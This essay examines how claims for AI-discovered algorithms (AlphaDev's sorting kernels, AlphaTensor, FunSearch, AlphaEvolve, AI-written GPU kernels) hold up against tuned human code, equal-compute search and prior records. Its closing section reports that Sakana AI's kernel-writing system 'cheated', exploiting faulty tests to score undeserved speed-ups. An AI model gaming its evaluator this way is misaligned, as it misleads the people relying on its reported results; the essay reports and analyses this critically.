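# Judging AI-discovered algorithms against tuned human code and historical records

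## What do these systems claim, and what should the claims be compared with?

Automated algorithm discovery is the use of computer search to find new algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for tasks such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. Since the 1980s, programmers have built "superoptimisers", tools that search for a faster program that does the same job as a given one, and researchers in genetic programming have evolved programs through mutation and selection. From 2022 on, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) published four systems that use large neural networks to propose candidate algorithms. Its researchers reported that each system found algorithms better than the best human ones they knew of.

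Calling a new algorithm better means comparing it with another algorithm or result, called the baseline. The same new algorithm can look like a breakthrough or a negligible improvement depending on the baseline chosen.

### The four systems

AlphaTensor, the first of these systems, searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A computer multiplies matrices by multiplying and adding single numbers. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that two 2 × 2 matrices need only seven of these multiplications instead of the usual eight. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for further reductions into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, a tensor T, which encodes the matrix product. In each move the player chooses three vectors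 u, v and w and subtracts their product u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the array. If the array reaches zero after R moves, T equals the sum of the R subtracted pieces, which gives an algorithm with R multiplications. The player loses one point per move, so algorithms with fewer multiplications score higher.

A year later, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, which plays a similar game with computer code. Its main target was the sorting kernel, a short routine that sorts a small, fixed number of items and that larger sorting programs call repeatedly. Each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic command to the processor, to the end of the program. The reward depends on how well the program sorts test sequences and on how short or fast it is.

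FunSearch, published in December 2023, uses an existing language model for code to write short Python functions, without training the model further or framing the problem as a game. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote the rest of each program by hand, leaving a gap for the critical function. Each prompt shows the model two earlier functions, the worse one first, and the header of a third for it to complete. The results took on the order of a million samples. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts these results among the first that a language model produced on open mathematical problems.

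AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved one function of ten or twenty lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Two of Google's Gemini models supply the edits, a fast one that produces many and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ideas. The team used the system on Google's data centres, chips and training software, and on more than 50 mathematical problems.

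All four systems run the same loop. A program called the evaluator checks and scores each candidate, and the score shapes the next round of candidates. The systems differ in how they use the scores. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use reinforcement learning, in which the scores train a neural network to suggest better moves, and neither contains a language model. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the better-scoring ones go into later prompts.

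Before the loop starts, people still have to write the evaluator, supply a first program and define the search space, which is the set of candidates the search can consider. Fawzi and colleagues, for instance, restricted the entries of their vectors to a small set of numbers, such as the integers from −2 to 2, and acknowledge that this could make the search miss efficient algorithms. The loop also needs a problem whose answers can be graded. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They describe it as built mainly for constructing objects with good numerical properties, not as a general solver of mathematical problems.

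### What kind of claim is it?

Some published claims are about faster code. Timing the code settles these claims for a particular processor, compiler and kind of input. Examples include AlphaDev's sorting routines and the 23% average speed-up that Novikov and colleagues report for a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini.

Other claims concern a better heuristic, a rule that gives good solutions quickly without a guarantee that they are the best. Examples are FunSearch's rule for packing items into bins and AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory while it still has processor time free, the leftover capacity goes to waste. Novikov and colleagues found that, once deployed, the Borg rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They evolved it on past snapshots of Google's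 workloads and tested it on recent ones that the search had not seen. This is good evidence that the rule works for Google, but rather weak evidence that it would work for a company with a different mix of jobs, because how well a heuristic performs depends on the cases it is used on.

A better mathematical bound or construction does not depend on a machine or a mix of jobs. In the cap set problem, for example, the goal is to find the largest set of points, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in n dimensions, such that no three lie on a line (with arithmetic that wraps around after 2). Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Anyone can check that no three of these points lie on a line, which proves for good that the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512.

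The AlphaTensor paper shows why operation counts and running times should be kept apart, though headlines about "faster algorithms" tend to blur them. In one experiment, the team reduced the number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices from 49 to 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In another, they added a reward for measured running time on a graphics processor or one of Google's own chips. The resulting algorithm ran faster on the target hardware than Strassen's method applied twice, even though it used the same number of multiplications and more additions. It was faster because the compiler could merge its operations efficiently. The version for one chip did less well on the other.

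### Three baselines

For a claim about speed or about a heuristic, the obvious comparison is with a **tuned human baseline**, the best human-designed code or method for the task, optimised with as much care as the new one. This comparison shows whether users gain anything that careful engineering would not have given them. Equal care matters because an AI search puts enormous effort into one narrow task, often on one processor, while a general library usually has to support many processors and data types. The library's code may therefore be much worse than what a specialist could write. When Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, announced algorithms "surpassing those honed by scientists and engineers over decades", they implicitly claimed to beat tuned human code, whether or not the paper's comparison supports that claim.

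**Compute-matched search** is a simpler search method given the same compute budget as the AI system. If it does equally well, the result is due to the budget or to the people who set up the problem, not to the AI method. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) complain in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that designers of code-evolution systems typically skip comparisons with simpler alternatives.

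Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with AlphaDev-S, a random-mutation search they built with the same instructions and correctness test, and gave it at least as much computing power and time. AlphaDev-S did worse when it started from an empty program. When it started from a near-optimal sorting program, it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five items, but its more complicated routines, which handle inputs of varying length, were slower. The team regards the empty start as the direct comparison because AlphaDev also starts from nothing. That seems right for judging how well the method learns, but the near-optimal start is the relevant comparison for an engineer who already has a good sorting routine.

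"The same budget" can also mean the same money, model calls, evaluations or time. AlphaDev-S, the plain search, tried as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. Limiting both to the same number of programs would have put AlphaDev-S at a severe disadvantage, but with equal machine time it matched AlphaDev on the simpler tasks. The budget should also include failed runs. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found the 512-point cap set, so a fair competitor should get the resources of all 140.

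An outsider cannot easily do this accounting for AlphaEvolve. Soon after the release, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that Novikov and colleagues had not published how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing the results had taken. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he asked for these figures for the unsuccessful attempts as well. Novikov and colleagues did compare the full system with a version that had evolution switched off, so that the model got the same starting program every time. They report that the full system did significantly better over the same compute budget on both tasks they tried.

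The remaining baseline is the **record**, the best value known for a problem in a precisely stated setting before the new result. Comparison with the record shows whether a result is new. AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications beat 49 only in arithmetic modulo 2, so the record for ordinary numbers stayed at 49, and AlphaEvolve's later 48 applies to matrices of complex numbers. The comparison also requires knowing the record. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, qualifies its estimate that AlphaEvolve matched the state of the art on about 75% of the mathematical problems with "to the best of our knowledge". The same caution has to apply to the 20% on which it reports an improvement, because both figures rest on the same reading of the literature.

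### An invented example

In a made-up example, an AI system produces a routine that runs in 54 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second), replacing a library routine that took 100 ns.

| Routine (invented figures) | Running time | Saving over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old library code | 100 ns | |
| Tuned human code | 60 ns | 40 ns |
| Plain search at the same cost as the AI system | 55 ns | 5 ns |
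| The AI system's code | 54 ns | 1 ns |

The developers can report a gain of 46 ns, and the figure is accurate. But 40 of the 46 were there for any specialist who sat down with the old code. Against tuned human code the gain is 6 ns, and a plain search would have found 5 of those for the same money. That leaves 1 ns for the AI method, a little under 2% of the running time, which is small enough to worry about measurement error. (Mankowitz and colleagues timed their final routines across 100 machines because effects such as cache misses disturb timings this short.)

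The library's users still save the full 46 ns, and if nobody was ever going to tune the old code by hand, the AI system is responsible for all of it. The split matters for predicting how the system would do on code that specialists have already tuned, where the 40 ns have been saved before the search begins.

Real cases are seldom ordered this neatly. If the plain search had stopped at 70 ns, the AI's code would beat it by 16 ns and tuned human code by 6 ns, and both margins would be worth reporting. The table also leaves out the historical record. If someone had posted a 54 ns routine on a forum ten years earlier, the AI's code would be just as fast but no longer new, and the tuned human baseline should have been 54 ns instead of 60.

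### Why checking correctness is not enough

Defenders of these systems often point out, fairly, that an evaluator screens every candidate. This addresses language models' tendency to produce plausible errors, but some checks are stronger than others. In AlphaTensor, a finished game proves that the algorithm is correct. Other cases depend on tests. The AlphaDev team used 80 sample inputs to test a routine that decodes a common data format. For the attention computation in Gemini-type models, Novikov and colleagues compared outputs on random inputs during the search, then had human experts confirm that the final code was correct for all inputs.

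Even a perfect check doesn't settle any of the three comparisons. One of AlphaEvolve's results shows this for users. The system proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a Google chip, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Novikov and colleagues add that software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement. They reasonably see value in making the change earlier, in the source description, but the finished chip would apparently have been much the same without AlphaEvolve's proposal.

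The check also cannot distinguish the AI method from one that uses less compute, since a plain search can use the same evaluator and its successful candidates pass the same test. Nor can the check establish novelty, because an evaluator for cap sets only counts points and checks for lines; it contains no information about what mathematicians have published. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the state of the art on an established open problem is a clear sign that the model did not simply retrieve the answer from its training data. This is a good argument if they identified the state of the art correctly. If an older paper already contained a better construction, perhaps in different notation, the evaluator would still have accepted the "new" one.

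## Was AlphaDev's sorting code faster than the best hand-written code?

In April 2022 the maintainers of libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM, replaced its routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. Gelmi (2022) submitted the new versions as patch D118029, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, and explained that reinforcement learning had generated them. A year later Mankowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that AlphaDev's routines improved sorting by up to 70% for five items and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

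Both figures compare AlphaDev's kernels with the old libc++ routines, which were slow for a reason specialists already knew how to fix. The kernels are about as fast as human code that includes the fix, slightly faster in some tests and slightly slower in others.

### The instruction that AlphaDev removed

A compare-and-swap takes two values and puts the smaller first. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swaps that sorts every possible input. Three compare-and-swaps are enough to sort three items A, B and C, first on B and C, then on A and C, then on A and B.

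On Intel and AMD processors, a compare-and-swap normally takes four instructions. The first copies one value into a spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), and the second compares the two values. The last two are conditional moves, which overwrite a register only if the comparison came out a particular way. The copy is needed because the first conditional move could overwrite a value that the second still needs. Three compare-and-swaps therefore take 12 instructions, and loading the items from memory and storing them again takes six more, for a total of 18 in the *Nature* paper's human benchmark. AlphaDev's program has 17. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) leaves out the loads and stores, so its counts are 12 and 11.

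The saving comes in the last compare-and-swap. After ordering B and C, the C++ version that Gelmi submitted does the following:

1. It puts the smaller of A and C into a spare register, t, and the larger into C's register. A's register still holds the original A.
2. It compares t with B.
3. If t is smaller than B, it leaves the registers of A and B alone. Otherwise it moves B into A's register and t into B's.

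An ordinary network would write t into A's register in the first step and then have to copy it out again before the last swap. The shorter program skips that copy. Its result is still correct, even though A's register, which should end up with the smallest item, may still hold the original A where t belongs. The register keeps the original A only when t is smaller than B. In that case t cannot be C, because the first compare-and-swap made C at least as large as B. So t is A, and the register already holds the right value. Mankowitz and colleagues express this as a formula, in which the smallest item, min(A, B, C), equals min(A, B) when B ≤ C.

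Ullrich and Hack point out that a compiler's usual methods for removing redundant copies cannot find the one AlphaDev removed, because finding it requires reasoning about minimums and maximums. They also explain why removing it may bring little benefit. A modern processor carries out a copy between registers mostly by relabelling them, without occupying its arithmetic units. The copy still takes up space in the instruction cache and time in the decoder, but it uses the fewest processor resources of the four instructions.

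### The baseline behind the 70%

Mankowitz and colleagues used two human baselines for these kernels, which are easy to confuse. They compared AlphaDev's program length with that of sorting networks, which they call the state of the art. A sorting network built from conditional moves is "branchless", meaning the processor executes the same instructions in the same order whatever the input. They compared running time, on the three processors they tested, with that of the existing libc++ routines, which were not sorting networks.

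Libc++ kept the old routines for data types that the new ones do not suit, so anyone can still inspect them. In the listing that accompanies Klauser's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024), the three-item routine is a set of nested if-statements. Each of these normally compiles to a branch, a point where the processor has to continue in one of two places. Processors predict which way a branch will go so that they don't have to wait. When the items are in random order, the processor has little to base the prediction on, and after a wrong prediction it discards the work it has started. Conditional moves avoid this wasted work because they don't require a prediction.

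According to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed these routines for over a decade. The 70% is the gain over the old library code, and it includes whatever a specialist could have gained by rewriting that code by hand.

The paper's supplement gives the full timings. Those below are in nanoseconds, evidently per item, for 32-bit unsigned integers in random order on an ARM processor.

| Items in the list | Old libc++ | With AlphaDev's kernels | Change |
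| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.31 | 2.11 | −51% |
| 4 | 4.83 | 2.05 | −58% |
| 5 | 5.52 | 2.15 | −61% |
| 16 | 9.59 | 9.15 | −4.6% |
| 1,024 | 28.5 | 27.7 | −2.6% |
| 262,144 | 51.8 | 50.9 | −1.7% |

Mankowitz and colleagues tested three types of number on three processors. Sorting five items took 59% to 79% less time across the nine combinations, so the claim of "up to 70%" is if anything an understatement. For 262,144 items, the results ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, and one of the nine was not statistically significant. The new kernels made long sorts of floating-point numbers slightly slower on the Intel processor. The 1.7% in the paper matches the ARM figure in the table, but the average of all nine results is closer to 1%.

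### Why the gain shrinks on long lists

The drop from 61% to 1.7% follows from Amdahl's law, a rule for what happens when one part of a program gets faster and the rest stays the same. If the part originally took a fraction p of the running time and now runs s times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s.

If kernels that take up a fraction p of a sort's running time become s times as fast, the total running time falls by p(1 − 1/s), which is at most p. On the ARM processor, AlphaDev's kernels ran between 2 and 2.6 times as fast as the old ones, but the long sort's running time fell by only 1.7%, so the kernels must have taken up only about 3% of the old running time. This is a rough estimate, since a kernel may behave differently inside a long sort. On this estimate, even kernels that took no time would have cut the long sort's running time by only about 3%.

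The kernels take up so little of the time because of how libc++ sorts. It picks a value, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and repeats this on each side until the pieces are short. In Gelmi's patch, a piece of three, four or five items goes to the matching kernel. For somewhat longer pieces, the library uses the three-item kernel on the first three items and then inserts the rest one at a time. A longer list needs more rounds of splitting, but each item still goes through a kernel at most about once. In the table, the saving per item is 0.4 ns for 16 items and 0.9 ns for 262,144, while the total time per item rises from under 10 ns to over 50 ns.

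A human-written change to another part of the same sorting function saved much more time on random numbers. In March 2022, a developer with the username nilayvaish rewrote the splitting step for numbers using BlockQuickSort, a method that also avoids branches. *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) reported that sorting 262,144 random 32-bit integers took 52% less time. That is about thirty times AlphaDev's percentage saving for the same kind of list, although the timings come from separate tests. The splitting step was clearly taking most of the time. However, lists of that length that were already in order took 45% longer to sort, so whether the change was worthwhile depends on what people sort.

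Arthur O'Dwyer, a reviewer of AlphaDev's patch, had made a similar point half in jest. O'Dwyer (2022) assumed that nobody really cared how fast the library sorted four or fewer items, and was happy to lose some speed there to gain speed on large arrays. The headline figure of 70% is for lists of five items, one more than his cut-off.

### Branchless code or the missing instruction?

Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the speed-up to both the branchless code and the removed instruction, but don't say how much each contributed. Their data for four items provide much of the answer.

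AlphaDev's program for sorting four items was no shorter than the human benchmark. Both had 28 instructions, and the routine that Gelmi submitted is a plain sorting network of five compare-and-swaps. That routine still improved on the old code by more than the three-item routine did, on every processor and with every type of number. On the Intel chip with 32-bit integers, the four-item routine saved 64% and the three-item routine 55%. The comparison isn't perfect, because the old four-item routine also had more branches to eliminate. Still, an ordinary network with no instructions removed was enough to produce a gain of the advertised size. The five-item routine, which uses the shortened step three times, saved 71%.

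Gelmi came across a second piece of evidence while the reviewers were discussing which data types the patch should cover. He tried the new routines on a C++ type for integers that may be missing, and found them no better than the old code on an Intel processor and worse on an ARM one: 2% slower for three items and about 14% slower for four and five. He thought the reason was that the compiler had not produced conditional moves for this type. If he was right, the three-item routine still had AlphaDev's shortened step and had lost only its branchlessness, and the whole gain went with it. (Comparisons are also more expensive for this type, which counts against the new routines for a separate reason.)

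The new routines make more comparisons on average, and Gelmi's team and the reviewers treated the patch as a trade of extra comparisons for fewer branches. For three items, the old routine made two or three comparisons, and the new one always makes three. Gelmi's team told the reviewers they were fairly certain that the patch would slow down sorts with complicated comparison rules. Dionne (2022), reviewing the patch, suggested using the new code only with trivial comparisons such as "less than", and the final version has that restriction. Klauser had also noticed poor results for four items. Gelmi replied that these came from tests that sort the same arrangement repeatedly, so that the processor soon predicts the branches correctly, and that he doubted such data were realistic.

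Programmers already knew about this trade. Mankowitz and colleagues say that sorting networks give efficient branchless code, which is why they chose them as the human benchmark for length. They cite work on the speed of networks for small inputs, including *Engineering faster sorters for small sets of items* (Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders, 2021). A specialist who set out to speed up libc++ in January 2022 would very likely have tried a branchless network, and would have gained most of the 70% without AI.

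The *Nature* paper contains one timing comparison against branchless human code, for different routines that accept any number of items up to three, four or five. These routines need some branches to find out how many items there are. The human benchmark checks the length and then calls the matching sorting network. AlphaDev's versions were 4%, 5% and 6% faster, with confidence intervals much narrower than the differences. This is the paper's best evidence that AlphaDev can beat decent human code, but the DeepMind team wrote the benchmark themselves, and a rival might have improved it. The paper describes AlphaDev's four-item version as "completely different" from the human one because it sorts three items first and then fits in the fourth. The old four-item routine in libc++ also does this, but with branches.

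AlphaDev's largest speedup raises the same doubt as the 70% figure. Mankowitz and colleagues report that its routine for decoding integers in Google's Protocol Buffers format is about three times as fast as the human version. They compared AlphaDev's branchless code with the open-source version current at the time, which contains branches, and don't say how fast a branchless version by a human specialist would have been.

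### Neri's shorter and faster programs

Mankowitz and colleagues also said they had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. Their proof was a brute-force enumeration of roughly 10³² programs that took more than three days. Within weeks of publication, Neri, an independent researcher, presented two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), one with 14 instructions and one with 15.

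The 14-instruction program contains a loop. It orders the first two items, then compares the second with the third. If those are in order, it stops. Otherwise, it swaps them and repeats. The processor executes 10 instructions if the third item was the largest to begin with and 20 if not, because it then runs some of the instructions twice. The average for three different numbers in random order is just under 17, and the loop also reintroduces branches.

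Neri included the 15-instruction program to answer the objection that the original claim covered only branchless code. The program makes three comparisons, combines the results into a single number, and uses that number to look up each item's sorted position in a small table. It has no loops or branches, but the table takes up 24 bytes that are not reflected in the instruction count. The program also uses carry-bit arithmetic instructions, which were apparently not available to AlphaDev.

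So the claim that no shorter program exists is false as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it, but a narrower version is true. Ullrich and Hack searched all programs made of copies, comparisons and conditional moves and confirmed that the minimum is 11 instructions, or 17 with loads and stores. They presume that DeepMind's brute-force proof used the same instructions. If so, the proof covers only the search space that the DeepMind team chose, which doesn't include Neri's programs.

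Neri's other challenge matters more for users. He wrote a plain C++ function that performs three ordinary compare-and-swaps with conditional expressions. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program. Excluding the time his test spent reading the list of cases, he found that it still ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program, depending on the processor and compiler. He claims no originality for the function and thinks someone had very likely written it before, which makes it a good example of a tuned human baseline.

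His test gives his own function an advantage. The compiler can rearrange that function to suit the surrounding code, but it has to leave AlphaDev's program as it is, because that program was in assembly code embedded in C++. The routines that libc++ adopted are in C++ and would share the advantage, so Neri's ratios are better evidence about the published assembly program than about the library.

Ullrich and Hack later timed all these programs on the same machine, using each author's best version in each test. Their results for three items are in milliseconds for a whole test run, and also include sorting programs that call the kernel for their last step.

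| Three-item kernel | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written, with branches | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
| Hand-written with local variables ("swap") | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Fastest kernel from Ullrich and Hack's search | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| Slowest kernel from the same search | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

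The first three rows of the "alone" column separate the two possible causes better than anything in the *Nature* paper. Both hand-written versions use the same algorithm, but the second keeps the values in local variables, which lets the compiler use conditional moves, and takes 76% less time. AlphaDev's program has one fewer instruction and takes practically the same time as the second. Ullrich and Hack give no error margins, so the difference between 6.6 and 6.7 is best treated as a tie.

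One disadvantage of hand-written C++ is that the compiler can turn branchless code back into branching code. Judging by the instruction counts, this happened to the "swap" version in the mergesort test (last column), where AlphaDev's program beat it by 2%. Neri's entry in that test, apparently his 15-instruction lookup-table program, was 6% faster than AlphaDev's. The lookup table therefore appears useful for speed as well as for shortening the program.

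### Instruction count and speed

The DeepMind team used program length as a stand-in for speed because running time is slow and noisy to measure, and because the two were almost perfectly correlated in their tests of branchless sorting programs, at 0.98 or above for three to seven items. But those tests compared programs of clearly different lengths, including some with several unnecessary instructions. Among programs of nearly the same length, length is a poor guide to which is faster. Ullrich and Hack's fastest and slowest kernels both have 17 instructions, counting loads and stores, yet the slowest takes almost twice as long when run on its own. In their standalone test of more than 5,600 programs, AlphaDev's kernel ranked 1,494th, behind the hand-written 18-instruction version at 928th. Kernels differ in speed partly because they differ in how many instructions have to wait for an earlier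 result, which an instruction count doesn't measure.

For routines with branches, the correlation between program length and measured time fell to 0.65 for up to three items, to about zero for four, and to −0.68 for five, where longer programs tended to be faster. This is why Mankowitz and colleagues had AlphaDev optimise measured time in those cases. They found a similar pattern in a programming competition problem, where AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but was 12% faster because it avoided multiplications. For the library patch, they submitted a five-item program with 43 instructions, although AlphaDev's shortest had 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++.

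### Finding the same kernels without learning

Ullrich and Hack mainly wanted to see whether a conventional search could find kernels like AlphaDev's. They presented the work in a session for distinguished papers at the CGO compiler conference in March 2025.

Their program builds kernels one instruction at a time and contains no neural network. For three items, it tracks what the registers hold for each of the six input orders. If two partial programs lead to the same register contents, it drops one, because any continuation would work equally well for both. It also drops a partial program that has overwritten the last copy of an item. Sorting turns six arrangements into one, so the number of arrangements left measures progress, and the search discards partial programs too far behind the best.

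| Search method | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaDev, learning from an empty program | 6 min | 30 min | about 1,050 min |
| AlphaDev-S, random changes to a working program | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | about 345 min |
| Ullrich and Hack, from an empty program | 97 ms | 2.4 s | 11 min |

The conventional search was about 95 times as fast as AlphaDev's learning agent for five items and thousands of times as fast for three. It ran on what Ullrich and Hack call a standard notebook, while DeepMind trained AlphaDev on its specialised AI chips. Ullrich and Hack could not rerun AlphaDev because its full code is not public, so the first two rows are DeepMind's published times. The comparison was not controlled, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to measurement, especially since the faster method ran on weaker hardware.

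DeepMind's own random search, AlphaDev-S, found faster programs than the learning agent at every size, and its four-item program was also faster than Ullrich and Hack's. But in these runs it started from near-optimal programs, and for three items it had only one instruction to remove.

Ullrich and Hack's times come from their most aggressive setting, which can discard optimal programs. A more cautious setting, which kept every optimal program for three items, took about 13 minutes for four instead of 2.4 seconds, so the advantage over AlphaDev's 30 minutes was much smaller. For five items, they report a length of about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, which is slightly more than AlphaDev's shortest program of 42. Their kernel was still 8% faster than AlphaDev's when they timed both. They also designed their measure of progress specifically for sorting, after AlphaDev had shown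 that shorter kernels existed. AlphaDev used some hand-written rules too, but it relied less on knowledge of the problem.

The conventional search could also list every shortest kernel and prove that no shorter one exists, which AlphaDev could not do. For three items it found all 5,602 shortest kernels, so Ullrich and Hack could time every one and keep the fastest. (Because the timings are noisy, picking the fastest of thousands slightly overstates its speed.) For four items they spent two weeks checking that no kernel of 19 instructions exists, which proves that 20 is the minimum with these instructions when loads and stores are left out. The standard network of five compare-and-swaps has exactly 20, which is why AlphaDev failed to improve on the human program for four items.

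Using different processor instructions made a bigger difference than searching harder for a better program. Intel and AMD processors can also compute the minimum or maximum of two numbers directly, using a separate set of registers. Ullrich and Hack used these instructions to write textbook sorting networks, with no instructions removed, which took 5.3, 8.1 and 12.2 ms for three, four and five items. Their own best kernels with conditional moves took 5.8, 9.5 and 14.8 ms, and AlphaDev's took 6.7, 10.4 and 16.2 ms. The textbook networks took over 20% less time than AlphaDev's kernels at every size, at least for the integers in this test. Searching for shorter programs with the minimum and maximum instructions gained about another 13%.

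### What became of the code

AlphaDev's kernels were still in libc++ after a substantial clean-up of the library's sorting code in 2024. According to LLVM's change history, the first version of the clean-up was made in August, then withdrawn because it appeared to slow sorting of small inputs. Klauser restored it on 30 October 2024, arguing that it also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger inputs and was worth having overall. He merged the old and new routines under common names and made the three-item kernel return whether it had moved anything. The compare-and-swap sequence, including AlphaDev's shortened step, stayed the same, and the branching versions were still used for other data types.

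The kernels have survived, which shows that they are correct and useful. The maintainers only had to decide whether the patch was better than their existing code, not whether AlphaDev's three-item kernel was better than a plain branchless one. For random numbers in short lists, the patch was plainly better. DeepMind's engineers deserve credit for that improvement, since nobody else had made it in over ten years.

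AlphaDev's hashing result is harder to judge. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that a program can use to find the data again quickly. When Mankowitz and Michi announced AlphaDev in 2023, they also claimed a 30% speed-up for a hash function on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. The *Nature* paper reports no hashing experiment and mentions hash functions only as something AlphaDev could "in theory" be used for. Without a baseline or timings in the paper, readers cannot tell whether AlphaDev beat a hash function carefully tuned for such short inputs or, as with sorting, one that was due for a rewrite.

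## Do other claimed speed-ups survive a properly tuned human competitor?

AlphaDev's sorting kernels were only about as fast as well-tuned human code. AI systems have since produced faster code for graphics processors and for Google's data centres, and an earlier program search found a new rule for training neural networks. How impressive those gains are depends on how much work people had put into the code they were compared with.

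### Tuning parity

Most fast programs have settings that somebody has to choose, and bad settings can slow a program down more than a bad algorithm can. A comparison has tuning parity if both programs run on the same hardware, with the same numerical precision and compiler options, and if the testers put as much effort into choosing settings for the old program as for the new one. Precision matters because a 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit one, so a program that uses 16-bit numbers can run up to twice as fast as one that uses 32-bit numbers when memory is the bottleneck, even if the two use the same algorithm.

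In a hypothetical example, two programs process data in blocks, and the user chooses the block size. The newer program's developers try four block sizes for it but run the older program only with its default of 32.

| Block size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer | 14 ms | 11 ms | **9 ms** | 12 ms |
| Incumbent | **12 ms** | not run | not run | not run |

They report that the newcomer takes 25% less time, 9 ms instead of 12. Then someone fills in the rest of the table.

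| Block size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer | 14 ms | 11 ms | **9 ms** | 12 ms |
| Incumbent | 12 ms | 12 ms | 10 ms | **8 ms** |

The incumbent takes 8 ms at its best setting, so the newcomer is slower. Running both programs with the same block size would not have been fair either, because each should be timed at its own best setting. At a block size of 128, the newcomer appears to be faster only because that size suits it better.

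Someone who always runs the existing algorithm with its default setting would save 3 ms by switching to the new one, but 4 ms by changing the setting instead.

### GPU kernels and their baselines

A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one step of a larger computation, such as a matrix multiplication. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's chips in a language called CUDA. AI companies run the same few kernels so often that even small speed-ups save them a lot of money.

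The usual test for AI-written kernels is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. As *CudaForge* (2025) explains, it scores each correct kernel by its speed relative to a reference program in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. By default, PyTorch runs operations one at a time. Suppose a program adds a number to every entry of a large array and then sets the negative entries to zero. PyTorch runs one kernel that reads the array and writes the sums, then a second that reads the sums and writes the result, for a total of four passes through memory. A single "fused" kernel needs only two. Since memory traffic limits the speed of such simple operations, the fused kernel takes about half the time.

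GPU programmers routinely fuse operations, and PyTorch's compiler does much of this automatically. A twofold speed-up over default PyTorch may therefore disappear when the baseline is compiled PyTorch, even without hand-tuning by a specialist.

The libraries that chip makers write for their own hardware are a much stronger baseline. NVIDIA's include cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural-network operations. Default PyTorch normally calls one of these libraries for a single large matrix multiplication, so the baseline in KernelBench is strong for some tasks and weak for others.

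Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelFoundry* that their system's kernels ran on average 2.3 times as fast as the reference code in KernelBench. They also survey earlier systems that were compared with NVIDIA's libraries on matrix multiplication. One reached at most 95% of the speed of cuBLAS, and another was 11% faster than a related NVIDIA library on 16-bit matrices. A system from ByteDance ran on average 2.11 times as fast as compiled PyTorch, according to *CUDA Agent Paper Review*, a personal blog post and so a weak source.

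The baseline also changes over time. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) notes that new versions of PyTorch, CUDA and cuDNN can change which library kernels PyTorch selects and how fast they run. It still compares its speed-ups with those Sakana AI measured against an older version of PyTorch using a different timing method. The two sets of speed-ups have different baselines, so a difference between them is hard to interpret.

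### Sakana AI's withdrawn claim

In early 2025 Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that faults in its own evaluation had given some kernels undeservedly high scores. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes Ha telling Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

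The company's researchers later measured the effect of such faults in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks they considered faulty, the average fell to 1.49, which is within Ha's range. Some tasks were faulty because the PyTorch code was needlessly slow, and others because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong answer.

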